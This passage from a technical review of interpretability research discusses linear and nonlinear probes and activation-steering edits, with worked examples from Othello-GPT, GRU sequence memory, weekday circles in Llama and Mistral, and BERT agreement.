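The pattern reverses for position. Across 36 trained models, a linear fit between activations and the coordinates of position and time had an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of 0.84 to 0.99 after attention, but only 0.08 to 0.86 after the MLP. The paper presents this drop as a loss of linear readability. The largest drop, from 0.842 to 0.078, was in a model with obstacles.

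That interpretation is uncertain, because the paper is inconsistent about the direction of the fit. The captions describe a probe that predicts the coordinates from the activation, but the account of the methods suggests a fit that predicts the activation from the coordinates. The two can give very different results. Suppose position $p$ is $-1$, 0 or 1 with equal frequency, and an MLP turns the activation $(p, 0)$ into $(p, 10p^2)$. A linear probe still reads $p$ without error from the first entry, but a linear fit from $p$ explains only about 3% of the activation's variance. Similarly, in the recurrent networks that the researchers trained for comparison, linear probes read position and time almost perfectly, but those coordinates explained only 48% to 79% of the activations' variance.

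If readability did fall, someone who probed only after the MLP would wrongly conclude that the model had no linear code for position. If only the share of variance fell, a supervised probe would still find position after the MLP, but a method that looks for the directions with the most variance might not. In both cases, the place to look for position is between the attention head and the MLP that uses its output, so it is worth probing after each component, not just after each layer.

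Even there, some of what the probe reads doesn't matter to the output. The obstacles give the walker the same possible moves, with the same probabilities, on three different squares, but the activations after attention still distinguish the three. In a one-layer model, the computation after attention only has to predict the next move, which doesn't require telling these squares apart.

### Convolutional probes that outrun the network

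A convolutional probe can read concepts that the rest of the network cannot if it has a wider receptive field or more nonlinear steps. Suppose a network processes a board, and its remaining layers are one layer of 3×3 filters with ReLU units, an average over all squares, and an output matrix. Each activation records only whether its square is a wall. The board has two walls in one row, well away from the edges, and the concept is whether they are three or five squares apart.

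A probe with a 7×7 window can easily tell the two cases apart, but the network's remaining layers can't, whatever their weights. In both cases, no 3×3 window contains both walls, so each wall appears alone in nine windows and the average over the board is identical. The probe would be perfectly accurate, but the difference it detects would have no effect on the network's behaviour.

More depth than a linear probe has is not a fault in itself. For "exactly one neighbouring wall", let $n$ be the number of neighbouring walls. The remaining layer can compute

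$$\mathrm{ReLU}(n) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(n-1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(n-2),$$

which is 1 when $n = 1$ and 0 for every other count, so a 3×3 probe with one hidden layer is a fair match. Trained one layer later, when only the average and the output matrix remain, the same probe is too strong. In general, $L$ remaining layers of 3×3 filters can combine locations within a window of $2L+1$ by $2L+1$ before the averaging, and a matched probe should have no wider window and no more than $L$ hidden layers.

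The rule excludes far fewer probes in recurrent networks. In the Sokoban agent, eight more layer updates follow the first one before each move, and the resulting activations carry over to the next move. That may well be enough computation to follow the decoded directions for three steps, as a probe can. The rule therefore can't exclude the possibility that the agent works out its move three steps ahead in the same way. Whether it does depends on the weights it learned.

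## Have concepts first found by nonlinear probes turned out to drive behaviour?

Researchers can test whether a network uses a concept by editing the concept and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Several groups have done this with the best-known concept that seemed to need a nonlinear probe, which comes from a network trained on the board game Othello.

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so working out the state of the board from a list of moves takes nontrivial computation.

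### A network that tracks the board

For *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on the move lists of 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each move was an arbitrary token such as "D3", and the training data contained no description of the board. The trained network's top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. It can't have done this by memorising games, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible first moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

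They then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty from the activation at the latest move. They also probed a second network, trained on about 112,000 championship games. The error rates at each network's best layer were, in percent:

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7 | 23.6 | 20.4 |
| One hidden layer | 25.4 | 9.4 | 1.7 |

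The untrained network serves as a control. Adding a hidden layer to its probe lowers the error by only about one point, so the probe can't work out the board by itself from whatever trace of the moves a random network preserves. Most of the board information that the probe reads from the trained network must therefore come from training.

The linear probes' errors also suggest that they could detect whether a square was occupied but could hardly read the colour of the disc. Always answering "empty" gives an error of 47%, so about 47% of the squares hold a disc. A probe that identified every empty square but guessed the colour of each disc at random would be wrong 23.5% of the time, and the linear probes did little better than this.

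To test whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues edited activations through the nonlinear probe. Let $p(x)$ be the probe's output for activation $x$, and let $B'$ be the current board with one disc flipped. They repeatedly moved the activation in the direction that most reduced the probe's loss $\mathcal{L}$ on $B'$:

$$x' = x - \alpha\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

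They edited only the activation at the latest move, starting at layer 4 (an appendix gives layer 5), and repeated the edit after each later layer. One edit was not enough because later layers also use the unedited activations of earlier moves. In one example, the layer after the first edit restored the disc's original colour.

If the edited board has $N$ legal moves, the network's top $N$ predictions should be exactly those moves. Li and colleagues counted an error for each illegal move among the predictions and each legal move missing from them. On 1,000 boards that can occur in play, the network averaged 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06 with the edit and 2.59 without it.

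They did not report edits in random directions, but a random disturbance is unlikely to produce exactly the right set of moves. The unreachable boards are the strongest evidence, because the network can't have learned their legal moves from games that contained them. The later layers evidently compute legal moves from a representation close to the board state.

The same edits can help explain single predictions. Li and colleagues changed each square in turn and recorded how far the probability of the predicted move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares with a large effect were almost always those that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, which is reasonable for a network that imitates expert play. The method misses some causes. If a move traps two lines of discs, changing a square in one line leaves the move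 legal, so neither line appears to matter.

In 2022, the board therefore looked like a concept that the network used but only a nonlinear probe could read. Li and colleagues concluded that the board's representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same trained network with different labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Their best probes had the following accuracies:

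| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at best layer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0 |
| One hidden layer | black, white, empty | 98.7 |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6 |

The relabelling works because, as explained earlier, colour is the product of ownership and whose turn it is. A probe needs only a few hidden units to compute it. For one square, let $m$ be $+1$ for "mine", $-1$ for "yours" and 0 for "empty", and let $t$ be $+1$ when black is to move and $-1$ when white is. Then

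$$\mathrm{ReLU}(m+t-1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-m-t-1)$$

is 1 if the disc is black and 0 otherwise. The first unit detects "mine, with black to move", and the second detects "yours, with white to move". Two more units do the same for white, so four hidden units per square are enough to translate ownership into colour. The turn itself is easy to read, since it normally depends only on whether the number of moves so far is odd or even.

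This also means a linear probe trained only on positions with black to move should read colour as well as it reads ownership, because "black" and "mine" are then the same label. Colour becomes hard for a linear probe to read when the dataset mixes positions with black to move and positions with white to move.

Nanda and colleagues could now edit the board by simply adding the probe's vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activation at each layer. They used Li and colleagues' error measure on 1,000 cases:

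| Edit | Errors when flipping a disc | Errors when removing a disc |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.723 | 2.73 |
| Gradient of the nonlinear probe | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Adding the linear probe's vector | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The simple edit worked as well as the gradient edit for flipping discs and better for removing them. It worked well only when applied at enough layers, perhaps because unedited layers restore the old board.

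There is also evidence that the network computes the board in terms of ownership. Some attention heads attend only to moves by the player about to move, and others only to the opponent's, so each head switches between black's and white's moves every turn. This pattern is easier to explain if the heads collect "my" moves and "your" moves than if the network tracks black and white.

But the board doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves often became readable at an earlier layer than the full board did. Near the end, most of the few empty squares are legal moves, so the network may have a shortcut. Editing the board still worked in the second half of the game, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without the edit. The network therefore seems to use the board even when it has another way to find legal moves. Explaining a late move in terms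 of a single disc may be correct but incomplete.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the finding to other models in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven kinds of language model, including T5, Mistral and Qwen2.5, to predict Othello moves. They report that the models learned similar board features, and that matching the models' representations to the board without supervision reached up to 99% accuracy. The original result is therefore less likely to be peculiar to one network, although this accuracy shows only that the board can be recovered from the representations.

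### Did the network ever represent black and white?

The Othello results can be read as showing either that colour was never the network's own concept, or that colour was a correct description all along, at a coarser level. I think each reading is right about a different claim.

The legal moves depend only on which discs belong to the player about to move. If every disc changed colour and it became the other player's turn, the legal moves would be the same, so colour affects the correct output only by showing who owns each disc.

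Flipping a single disc can't show whether the network uses colour or ownership, because the player to move stays the same. With black to move, changing a disc from white to black also changes it from "yours" to "mine". This explains why edits through a colour probe worked so well even though the network seems to store ownership.

A different edit could separate colour from ownership by reversing the turn recorded in the activation while leaving the ownership of every disc unchanged. The nonlinear probe would then read each black disc as white and each white disc as black. If the predicted moves stayed the same, colour would have no effect of its own. Neither Li and colleagues nor Nanda and colleagues report this experiment. I expect the moves would stay the same, given how well the ownership edits work.

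If you know whose turn it is, you can translate colours into ownership and back without losing anything, so "the network tracks the board and uses it to choose moves" is true in either vocabulary. An explanation such as "this move is legal because that disc is white" also correctly predicts what would happen if the disc were black, as long as the turn doesn't change. But the claim that the representation is essentially nonlinear didn't hold up. Nanda and colleagues say that their results add to the earlier work and don't contradict it.

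They are more doubtful that there is always a fact about which concept the network represents. They imagine a physics model that computes gravity and has a neuron holding the squared distance between two objects. The neuron could be a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, and they suggest the choice "may be in the eye of the beholder".

That seems right for distance. A distance and its square determine each other, so any edit to one also edits the other, and no experiment could show that the model uses only one of them. But colour can change while ownership stays fixed, and vice versa, so an experiment could show whether the model uses only one of those.

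### Shared parts in the linear code

Nanda and colleagues' probe has a separate direction for each of the three states of each of the 64 squares, 192 in all. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether these directions are built from shared parts. Their probe learns a vector $r_s$ for each square and a vector $f_c$ for each state ("mine", "yours" or "empty"). It also learns a linear map $M$ that turns the activation $h$ into a matrix, and it scores each combination by

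$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^\top M(h)\, f_c$$

The name comes from the tensor product of $r_s$ and $f_c$, the table of all products of their entries. The probe is still linear, although its formula multiplies three learned parts, because $r_s$ and $f_c$ are fixed after training and each score is then a weighted sum of the entries of $h$. It differs from an ordinary linear probe only in requiring its 192 weight vectors to share parts, so its success is not evidence of a nonlinear code.

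The probe used 52 numbers for each square and two for each state, which gave it 56,582 weights. The ordinary linear probe had 98,304, and both reached about 99% accuracy. When Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg compressed the ordinary probe to the same number of weights as theirs by keeping only its 80 most important dimensions, its accuracy fell to 85%. They infer that their probe has found more than a general low-dimensional pattern. The comparison somewhat favours their probe, because the matrix $M(h)$ has 104 entries, which lets the probe read 104 dimensions of the activation rather than 80, and because they compressed the ordinary probe after training instead of training a smaller one.

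The vectors for the squares reflect the layout of the board. About 60% of the vectors' nearest neighbours belonged to squares that touch on the board. The row and column distances between squares explained 54% of the variance in how similar their vectors were, compared with 24% when the same kind of probe read a random code for the same boards. Some of the geometry therefore comes from which boards occur in Othello, but probably not all of it.

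To edit a square, they replaced the old state's vector with the new state's vector in the matrix and translated the change back into the activation. Errors on 1,000 cases were close to zero, even for edits to several squares at once. They tried a range of edit strengths for each case, which probably makes the results look better than a single fixed strength would.

Ordinary linear edits also had errors close to zero. Since the two probes have nearly the same 192 directions, these edits can't show whether the network stores squares and states as separate parts. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg say they don't claim it does.

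### A code that uses size instead of direction

In Othello, better labels removed the need for a nonlinear probe. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) studied a case where relabelling helped for some networks but not for others. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read one token at a time and update a single vector, the state, at each step. The GRUs had to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. When the repetition begins, the state is all that remains of the input, so a network that repeats the sequence correctly must be using what the state holds, and the only uncertainty is how the state stores the sequence.

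Csordás and colleagues first guessed that each position in the sequence has its own linear subspace of the state. They tested this with an *interchange intervention*, which replaces part of the state for one sequence with the matching part from another. If the guess is right, the network should repeat the first sequence with the corresponding token from the second. They searched for the best division of the state into these subspaces.

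Their second guess was a relabelling, in which the network stores pairs of neighbouring tokens instead of single ones. Their third was that it stores each position at a different magnitude. The table gives the success rates of the three edits, in percent, by the number of entries in the state:

| Edit | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, single tokens | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
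| Linear, neighbouring pairs | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Magnitude | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

Relabelling raised the success rate from 18% to 97% in networks of size 256, although the pair edit is also the easier test because it replaces more of the state. Relabelling didn't help networks of the two smallest sizes, even though they repeated 95% and 97% of sequences correctly.

Csordás and colleagues also built a toy model of the magnitude code. Each token has a single vector $e$, whatever its position, and each position shrinks it by a further factor of 0.4. After reading the tokens A, B and C, the state is

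$$h = e_A + 0.4\,e_B + 0.16\,e_C$$

The output step picks the strongest token, A. The network then receives A as its next input and subtracts $e_A$, which leaves B as the strongest token. Repeating this removes the tokens one at a time, like the layers of an onion. The factor must be below one half so that each token outweighs all the later ones combined.

A linear probe can't recover such a sequence because a token has the same direction at every position. A weighted sum that responds to B in second place responds two and a half times as strongly to B in first place. The toy code satisfies the formula $\sum_j z_j w_j$ if "B in second place" counts as a concept with the vector $0.4\,e_B$, but "B in first place" then has a parallel vector, and a weighted sum alone can't separate the two. Csordás and colleagues therefore count the code as a counterexample to the strong linear representation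 hypothesis.

To change the token at position $j$ in a real GRU, they subtracted the old token's vector and added the new one's, both scaled for that position:

$$h' = h + s_j \odot (E_{\text{new}} - E_{\text{old}})$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each entry has its own scale. The token vectors $E$ and the scales $s_j$ were learned from data. Fixing the terms that let the scale vary freely with position reduced success at size 64 from 87% to 21%.

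Once the old token is known, the edit is just an addition. The hard part is reading the old token, which a probe with one hidden layer couldn't do. At size 64, it recovered only 4% of sequences, and the linear probe recovered 1%. A probe that reads and removes one token at a time recovered 97%, and a newly trained decoder of the same form as the network's own recovered 98%. Someone who had tried only the linear and one-hidden-layer probes would have concluded that the state didn't hold the sequence, even though the network was repeating it.

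The two probes failed because they had to read all the tokens at once, while the network reads them over several steps and uses each one to find the next. When Csordás and colleagues stopped feeding the network its own outputs during repetition, GRUs of size 64 learned a different code. The linear edit for pairs then worked 95% of the time and the magnitude edit only 41%. So the magnitude code arose from both the small size of the state and the way the network would later read it.

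The magnitude edit also worked 94% of the time in the largest GRUs, where linear edits showed that each position has its own subspace. Csordás and colleagues think the edit can imitate this subspace code by scaling different entries differently. A successful edit therefore doesn't establish which code a network uses. They also point out that a magnitude code suits only tasks that read items in a fixed order. They found it only in small networks, and they suspect that larger models could have similar codes but didn't test this.

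### The circle of weekdays

The circle of weekdays described earlier spans two directions instead of one, but two linear probes can locate a day on it, so reading it doesn't require a nonlinear probe.

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles when they calculate with days and months. They gave models all 49 prompts of the form "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar prompts about months. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the weekday prompts and 143 of the month prompts correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 right, about what guessing would give (7 and 12). Its activations also contain both circles, but it doesn't use them successfully for this task.

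In Llama and Mistral, Engels and colleagues edited the activation at the word for the starting day or month. They fitted two linear probes that together placed the days on a circle, then moved the activation to another day's point. They also replaced everything outside this plane with its average over all prompts, so the model couldn't get the original day from elsewhere in the activation. In the early layers, this shifted the model's answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the final token.

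The edit also works with a plane that Engels and colleagues found at layer 8 of Mistral using a sparse autoencoder, without labelled days. They measured the score of the original answer minus that of the new one, so a negative number means the edit succeeded. The average was $-2.01$ for this plane and $-2.58$ for the plane fitted with labels. When they applied both planes at layer 6 instead, the average was $-2.32$ for the autoencoder's plane but $0.029$ for the one fitted with labels.

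This is good evidence that the models use the plane to identify the starting day. It doesn't establish the stronger claim by Engels and colleagues that the circles are the "fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks, because a model could read the day from the circle and then do the addition in some other way. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Feucht and colleagues as finding that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle in its calculation. According to the paper's title, Llama uses base-10 addition.

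Researchers also disagree about the arcs between the days. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a smooth curve through the activations for the seven days and steered along it. They found that distances along the curve correlated strongly with distances between the model's outputs, and they recommend steering along such curves as a general method.

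Gupta and colleagues attribute the smooth change in outputs to the late layer at which Wurgaft and colleagues steered. At layer 28 of Llama's 32 layers, the model had little computation left, so small changes carried over fairly directly to the output scores. When Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2 on the same prompts, the output barely changed near each day and then changed abruptly between days, as it would in a model with seven separate states for the days.

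They also looked for sentences that would place an activation between two days. For prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the circle, rather than to a point partway along the arc. When the prompt gave both days equal weight, the average distance from the centre was 21 to 27% smaller than when it specified one day.

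In ordinary web text, the activations for each day of the week were widely scattered, but most of the scatter came from contexts that shift the activations for all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shared shift, the activations formed seven clusters.

They acknowledge a weakness in their evidence from layer 2. The abrupt changes come partly from the model's output scores for the weekday words, and researchers don't yet know how reliably such changes mark the boundaries between states. The experiments with uncertain days and web text don't depend on these changes and also support seven states. Engels and colleagues' results from editing one day to another remain valid, because their edits always moved the activation to one of the seven points.

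### Probe type and use

The Othello results are the clearest evidence that needing a nonlinear probe doesn't show whether a network uses a concept. Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues studied the same trained network. The probe needed a hidden layer with only one of their two sets of labels, though the network computed its moves the same way in both cases.

The other cases also suggest that the kind of probe needed to read a concept doesn't show whether the network uses it. The smallest GRUs have to use a sequence that neither a linear probe nor an ordinary nonlinear one can read. Linear methods can find a circle of weekdays in GPT-2, but GPT-2 can't do the weekday arithmetic. A concept that needs a nonlinear probe can also go unused. In the constructed example, a wide convolutional probe could locate the two walls, but the rest of the network could not. Colour in Othello may be a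 real example, if the network's moves depend on it only through ownership.

We can't infer from these cases how common each combination is, because there are only a few, researchers chose them because they looked interesting, and the Othello networks and GRUs each learned a single artificial task. In these two cases, the demands of the task were a better guide to whether the network used the concept than the type of probe was. A GRU can't repeat a sequence it hasn't stored, and predicting legal Othello moves for a whole game would be hard without tracking who owns which disc.

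## How do you steer a concept that has no single direction?

Nanda and colleagues could edit Othello-GPT's representation of the board by adding a vector because "mine" and "yours" each have a direction at every square. In the smallest GRUs, the edit that worked depended on the token already in place. A concept with no single direction usually needs an edit that likewise depends on the current activation.

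In the $ab$ example, adding $(-2, 0)$ turns $(1,1)$ into $(-1,1)$ and lowers the product from $+1$ to $-1$. The same vector turns $(1,-1)$ into $(-1,-1)$ and raises the product from $-1$ to $+1$. Over all four activations, the changes cancel out. The activations average $(0,0)$ whether the product is $+1$ or $-1$, so a difference of averages, like the one Nadaf steered with, is the zero vector, which changes nothing.

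Adding a long enough vector can force the sign of the product. For example, adding $(2,2)$ moves the four activations to $(3,3)$, $(3,1)$, $(1,3)$ and $(1,1)$, whose products are all positive. But it also makes $a$ and $b$ always positive, so the network can no longer use their signs for anything else. Such an edit has low *intervention selectivity*, meaning it disturbs concepts other than its target. Three of the four new activations also lie outside the set that the downstream layers normally receive.

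On a circle, adding a fixed vector fails in another way. The vector $(-1,1)$ moves $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$, a quarter turn around the unit circle. Added again, it gives $(-1,2)$, which is more than twice the circle's radius from the centre. If the downstream layers use only the angle, this second step turns the point by about 27 degrees instead of 90. A rotation works everywhere on the circle, but the vector it adds is different at each point.

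Even a concept with its own direction can be hard to set with a fixed vector. Suppose a linear probe gives readings of 0, 5 and 10 on three inputs, and all three should end up between 8 and 9. Adding a fixed vector shifts every reading by the same amount, so the lowest and highest stay 10 apart. Buurmeijer and colleagues found that a fixed vector in a robot model moved the average reading into the target range but left individual readings outside it.

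### The smallest edit that changes the reading

Their solution is to compute a new edit for each activation. If $f$ is the probe and $x$ the activation, they look for the shortest vector $u$ that brings the reading into the target range:

$$\min_u \lVert u \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \xi_{\min} \le f(x+u) \le \xi_{\max}$$

For a linear probe $f(x) = \langle w, x\rangle + c$, the answer has a closed form:

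$$u = \begin{cases} (\xi_{\min} - f(x))\, w / \lVert w \rVert^2 & \text{if } f(x) < \xi_{\min} \\ (\xi_{\max} - f(x))\, w / \lVert w \rVert^2 & \text{if } f(x) > \xi_{\max} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This is the adaptive edit from the Sokoban study with an upper limit added.

With a nonlinear probe, finding the smallest edit may be a *nonconvex* problem, because two activations can both give the desired output while points on the line between them do not. For example, the two-unit probe for $ab$ outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-a-b) - 1 = |a+b| - 1$. To raise the output at $(1,-1)$ from $-1$ to $+1$, an edit has to make $a+b$ equal to 2 or $-2$. The two shortest edits are equally long and end at $(2,0)$ and $(0,-2)$. The point halfway between those endpoints is $(1,-1)$, the original activation.

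Such problems have no general closed-form solution, so the usual method is to take small steps along the gradient of the probe's output, as Li and colleagues did with their Othello model. The gradient is the direction in which the output changes fastest from the current point. But at $(1,-1)$, both hidden units are off and standard software treats the gradient as zero, so the edit never starts. At the slightly different activation $(1.1, -1)$, the first unit is on, and the steps lead to $(2.05, -0.05)$.

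### Edits that satisfy only the probe

Suppose the downstream layers multiply $a$ by $b$, as an attention head can. The probe and the network then agree on all four activations that occur in the data. But at $(2,0)$, where the shortest edit ends, the probe outputs $+1$ and the network computes $2 \times 0 = 0$. From $(1.1,-1)$, the gradient steps reach a point where the product is about $-0.1$. The edit achieves the target probe output but moves the network's product only about halfway from $-1$ to $+1$.

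*Adversarial examples* in image recognition work in a similar way. A tiny change to a photograph of a panda, chosen by following a classifier's gradient, can make the classifier label it a gibbon, although it still shows a panda. Training fixes a probe's output only near the activations in its training set. Elsewhere the output is more or less arbitrary, so a search for the smallest change to the activations that changes the output will tend to find one that relies on this arbitrary behavior. Nonlinear probes are more prone to this because their output can vary with the activations in many more ways.

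A linear probe can fail in this way too. Suppose two entries of the activation always hold the same number, and the network uses only the first. A probe that puts all its weight on the second would be perfectly accurate, but editing the activation along those weights would change only the second entry, which the network ignores.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) provide a real example with a linear probe in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, which studies a robot model called $\pi_{0.5}$. They trained probes to predict task progress, measured as the share of the task remaining. At the first layer of the model's language part, a linear probe explained 95% of the variance. They then used the edit along $w$ to move that probe's prediction forward by a fifth of the task. The predictions of separate probes at later layers did not change, and the robot's planned movements remained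 far from those in the demonstration at that later point.

Another of their tests suggests why. When they changed which object the instruction named, the first-layer probe's readings stayed nearly the same, so the probe was probably estimating progress from the images alone. Later layers could presumably make their own estimate from the images, which the edit left mostly intact.

The test of behaviour is also rather strict. Even if the edit changed the robot's estimate of its progress, the robot would still see its arm in the old position, so its movements might reasonably differ from those later in the demonstration. The unchanged readings at later layers are therefore better evidence that the edit failed. Bhardwaj and colleagues also trained a probe at layer 10 that did respond to the instruction, but it explained only 33% of the variance on ordinary inputs, and they did not use it in their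 steering experiment.

### Completeness and intervention selectivity

Checking an edit with the probe that produced it is circular, so one can use a second probe trained on separate data. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, call this a *validation probe* and use it to measure two properties. *Completeness* is how fully the edit has changed the target concept. If $\hat P$ is the validation probe's distribution over the concept's values after the edit, and $P^*$ puts all the probability on the intended value, then

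$$\text{completeness} = 1 - \delta(\hat P, P^*)$$

where $\delta$ is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. For a concept with two values, completeness is simply the probability that the validation probe gives to the intended value.

Intervention selectivity compares the validation probe's distributions for another concept before and after the edit, $P$ and $\hat P$:

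$$\text{selectivity} = 1 - \frac{\delta(\hat P, P)}{m}$$

Here $m$ is the largest possible change from that starting point. If the probabilities of the other concept's two values go from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is 0.3, $m$ is 0.9, and selectivity is about 0.67. Canby and colleagues combine completeness and selectivity into *reliability*, their harmonic mean. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but low reliability, because its completeness is low.

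They tested edits on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the model has to choose between "locks" and "lock". The target concept was whether the subject ("boy") is singular or plural. The other concept was the number of the noun just before the blank ("keys"), which shouldn't affect the verb. They balanced the validation probes' training data so that the two concepts were independent. Otherwise, a probe might have predicted one concept partly from the other.

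The main linear edit, AlterRep, pushes an activation across the boundaries of a series of linear classifiers. The nonlinear edits follow the gradient of a probe with a hidden layer, under the condition that no entry of the activation changes by more than a set amount. They use three algorithms designed to create adversarial examples: FGSM takes one large step, PGD takes many small ones, and AutoAttack combines several attacks. Two more linear methods, INLP and RLACE, try to erase the concept instead of setting it to the opposite value. At BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable strength, the results were:

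| Edit | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | linear, sets the value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | nonlinear, sets the value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PGD | nonlinear, sets the value | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AutoAttack | nonlinear, sets the value | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| INLP | linear, erases | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | linear, erases | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

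The linear edit did clearly better here, mainly because it disturbed the other noun less. In layers 1 to 9, all three nonlinear edits were more reliable than AlterRep, and FGSM and PGD at layer 4 gave the best results of any layer. AlterRep did better again in layers 10 to 12. This fits the idea that a concept may be encoded nonlinearly at first and become linear before the output.

The 2024 version of the paper says that nonlinear edits are more reliable in early and middle layers and linear edits in later ones. But the abstract of the published version, *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2025), says that nonlinear edits are "almost always more reliable". The 2024 summary matches the figures above, in which the linear edit does much better at the last layer.

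The evidence that nonlinear edits work better in early layers comes only from validation probes. Canby and colleagues measured the effect on BERT's choice of verb only for edits at the last layer. At that layer, AlterRep reduced BERT's accuracy from 98.6% to nearly zero at most strengths, as expected if the edit swapped singular and plural. The gradient edits could reduce accuracy as much, but only at strengths beyond their most reliable setting, where they disturbed the other noun even more. An edit at layer 4 may succeed according to an independent probe but still have little effect on the verb BERT chooses.

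The nonlinear edits also differ from the linear ones in both the probe and the algorithm: they use a nonlinear probe and attack algorithms that can change every entry of the activation a little. The algorithms may account for some of the nonlinear edits' low selectivity. Running the same algorithms on a linear probe would separate the two effects, but none of the six methods in the comparison does this.

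### Editing in other coordinates

Another approach is to find coordinates in which the concept does have a direction, edit there and convert back. Kim (2026), in *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models*, writes this as

$$h' = f^{-1}\Big(f(h) + \sum_i \alpha_i e_i\Big)$$

where $f$ is an invertible map, $e_i$ is the direction of the $i$-th new coordinate, and $\alpha_i$ is the amount to add to it. If $f$ is a linear map, this reduces to adding a fixed combination of vectors to $h$, so ordinary steering is a special case. If $f$ is nonlinear, the same change in the new coordinates can become a different change to each activation.

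For the $ab$ example, a suitable map is $f(a,b) = (ab,\, b)$. If $b$ isn't zero, dividing the first coordinate by the second recovers $a$, so the map can be inverted. The activation $(1,-1)$ maps to $(-1,-1)$. Adding 2 to the first coordinate gives $(1,-1)$, which converts back to $(-1,-1)$, whose product is $+1$. The activation $(-1,1)$ maps to $(-1,1)$, and adding 2 gives $(1,1)$, which converts back to $(1,1)$. Adding the same vector in the new coordinates thus changes the product from $-1$ to $+1$ for both activations, and both end at points that occur in the data. Polar coordinates do the same for the circle, because adding 90 degrees to the angle gives a quarter turn from any starting point.

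The map also determines what the edit keeps fixed. Editing the product with $f(a,b) = (ab, b)$ keeps $b$ and changes $a$, while using $(ab, a)$ keeps $a$ and changes $b$. Both maps are invertible on the four activations and set the product correctly, but if the network also uses $a$ for something else, only the second map avoids disrupting that use. To choose between them, a researcher has to know which other concepts matter.

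In real networks nobody knows the right formula in advance, so Kim learns $f$ from data. In two language models, a nonlinear edit at one position changed refusal behaviour about as much as linear edits at many positions. The learned map is itself a powerful neural network, which affects whether a successful edit proves that the language model uses the concept.

### Moving along a curve or inside a block

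If a concept's activations lie on a known curve, an edit can follow the curve without a map of the whole activation space. Let $\gamma(t)$ be the point on the curve for value $t$. Changing the value from $t$ to $t'$ then means

$$h' = h - \gamma(t) + \gamma(t')$$

The edit subtracts the old point, adds the new one, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. On the unit circle, a quarter-turn edit moves $(0,1)$ to $(-1,0)$, as a rotation does. The straight line from $(1,0)$ to the opposite point $(-1,0)$ passes through the centre, where the angle is undefined. The path along the curve avoids the centre, but it can still pass through stretches that the network doesn't use, as it seems to between the days of the week.

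To use this formula, one must first find the curve. An ordinary sparse autoencoder represents every concept by a single direction, so it tends to break a curve into many pieces. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, instead group the directions into *blocks* and allow only a few blocks to be active at once. They describe an activation as

$$x \approx \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g$$

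where $S$ is the set of active blocks, $D_g$ holds the directions of block $g$, and $z_g$ holds the activation's coordinates inside the block. The length of $z_g$ shows how strongly the concept is present, and its direction shows which variety of the concept it is. A method that learns such blocks is a *block-sparse featurizer*.

They first tried the method on synthetic activations, made by adding up points from known circles, spheres and other shapes. Their three versions recovered 93 to 97% of the variance of each shape, while an ordinary sparse autoencoder recovered about 53%. The test favoured the method because they built the data to match its assumptions. On DINOv3, a recent image model trained without labels, blocks of two to four dimensions described the activations in the fewest bits. Blocks with room for 16 dimensions effectively used only about three on average.

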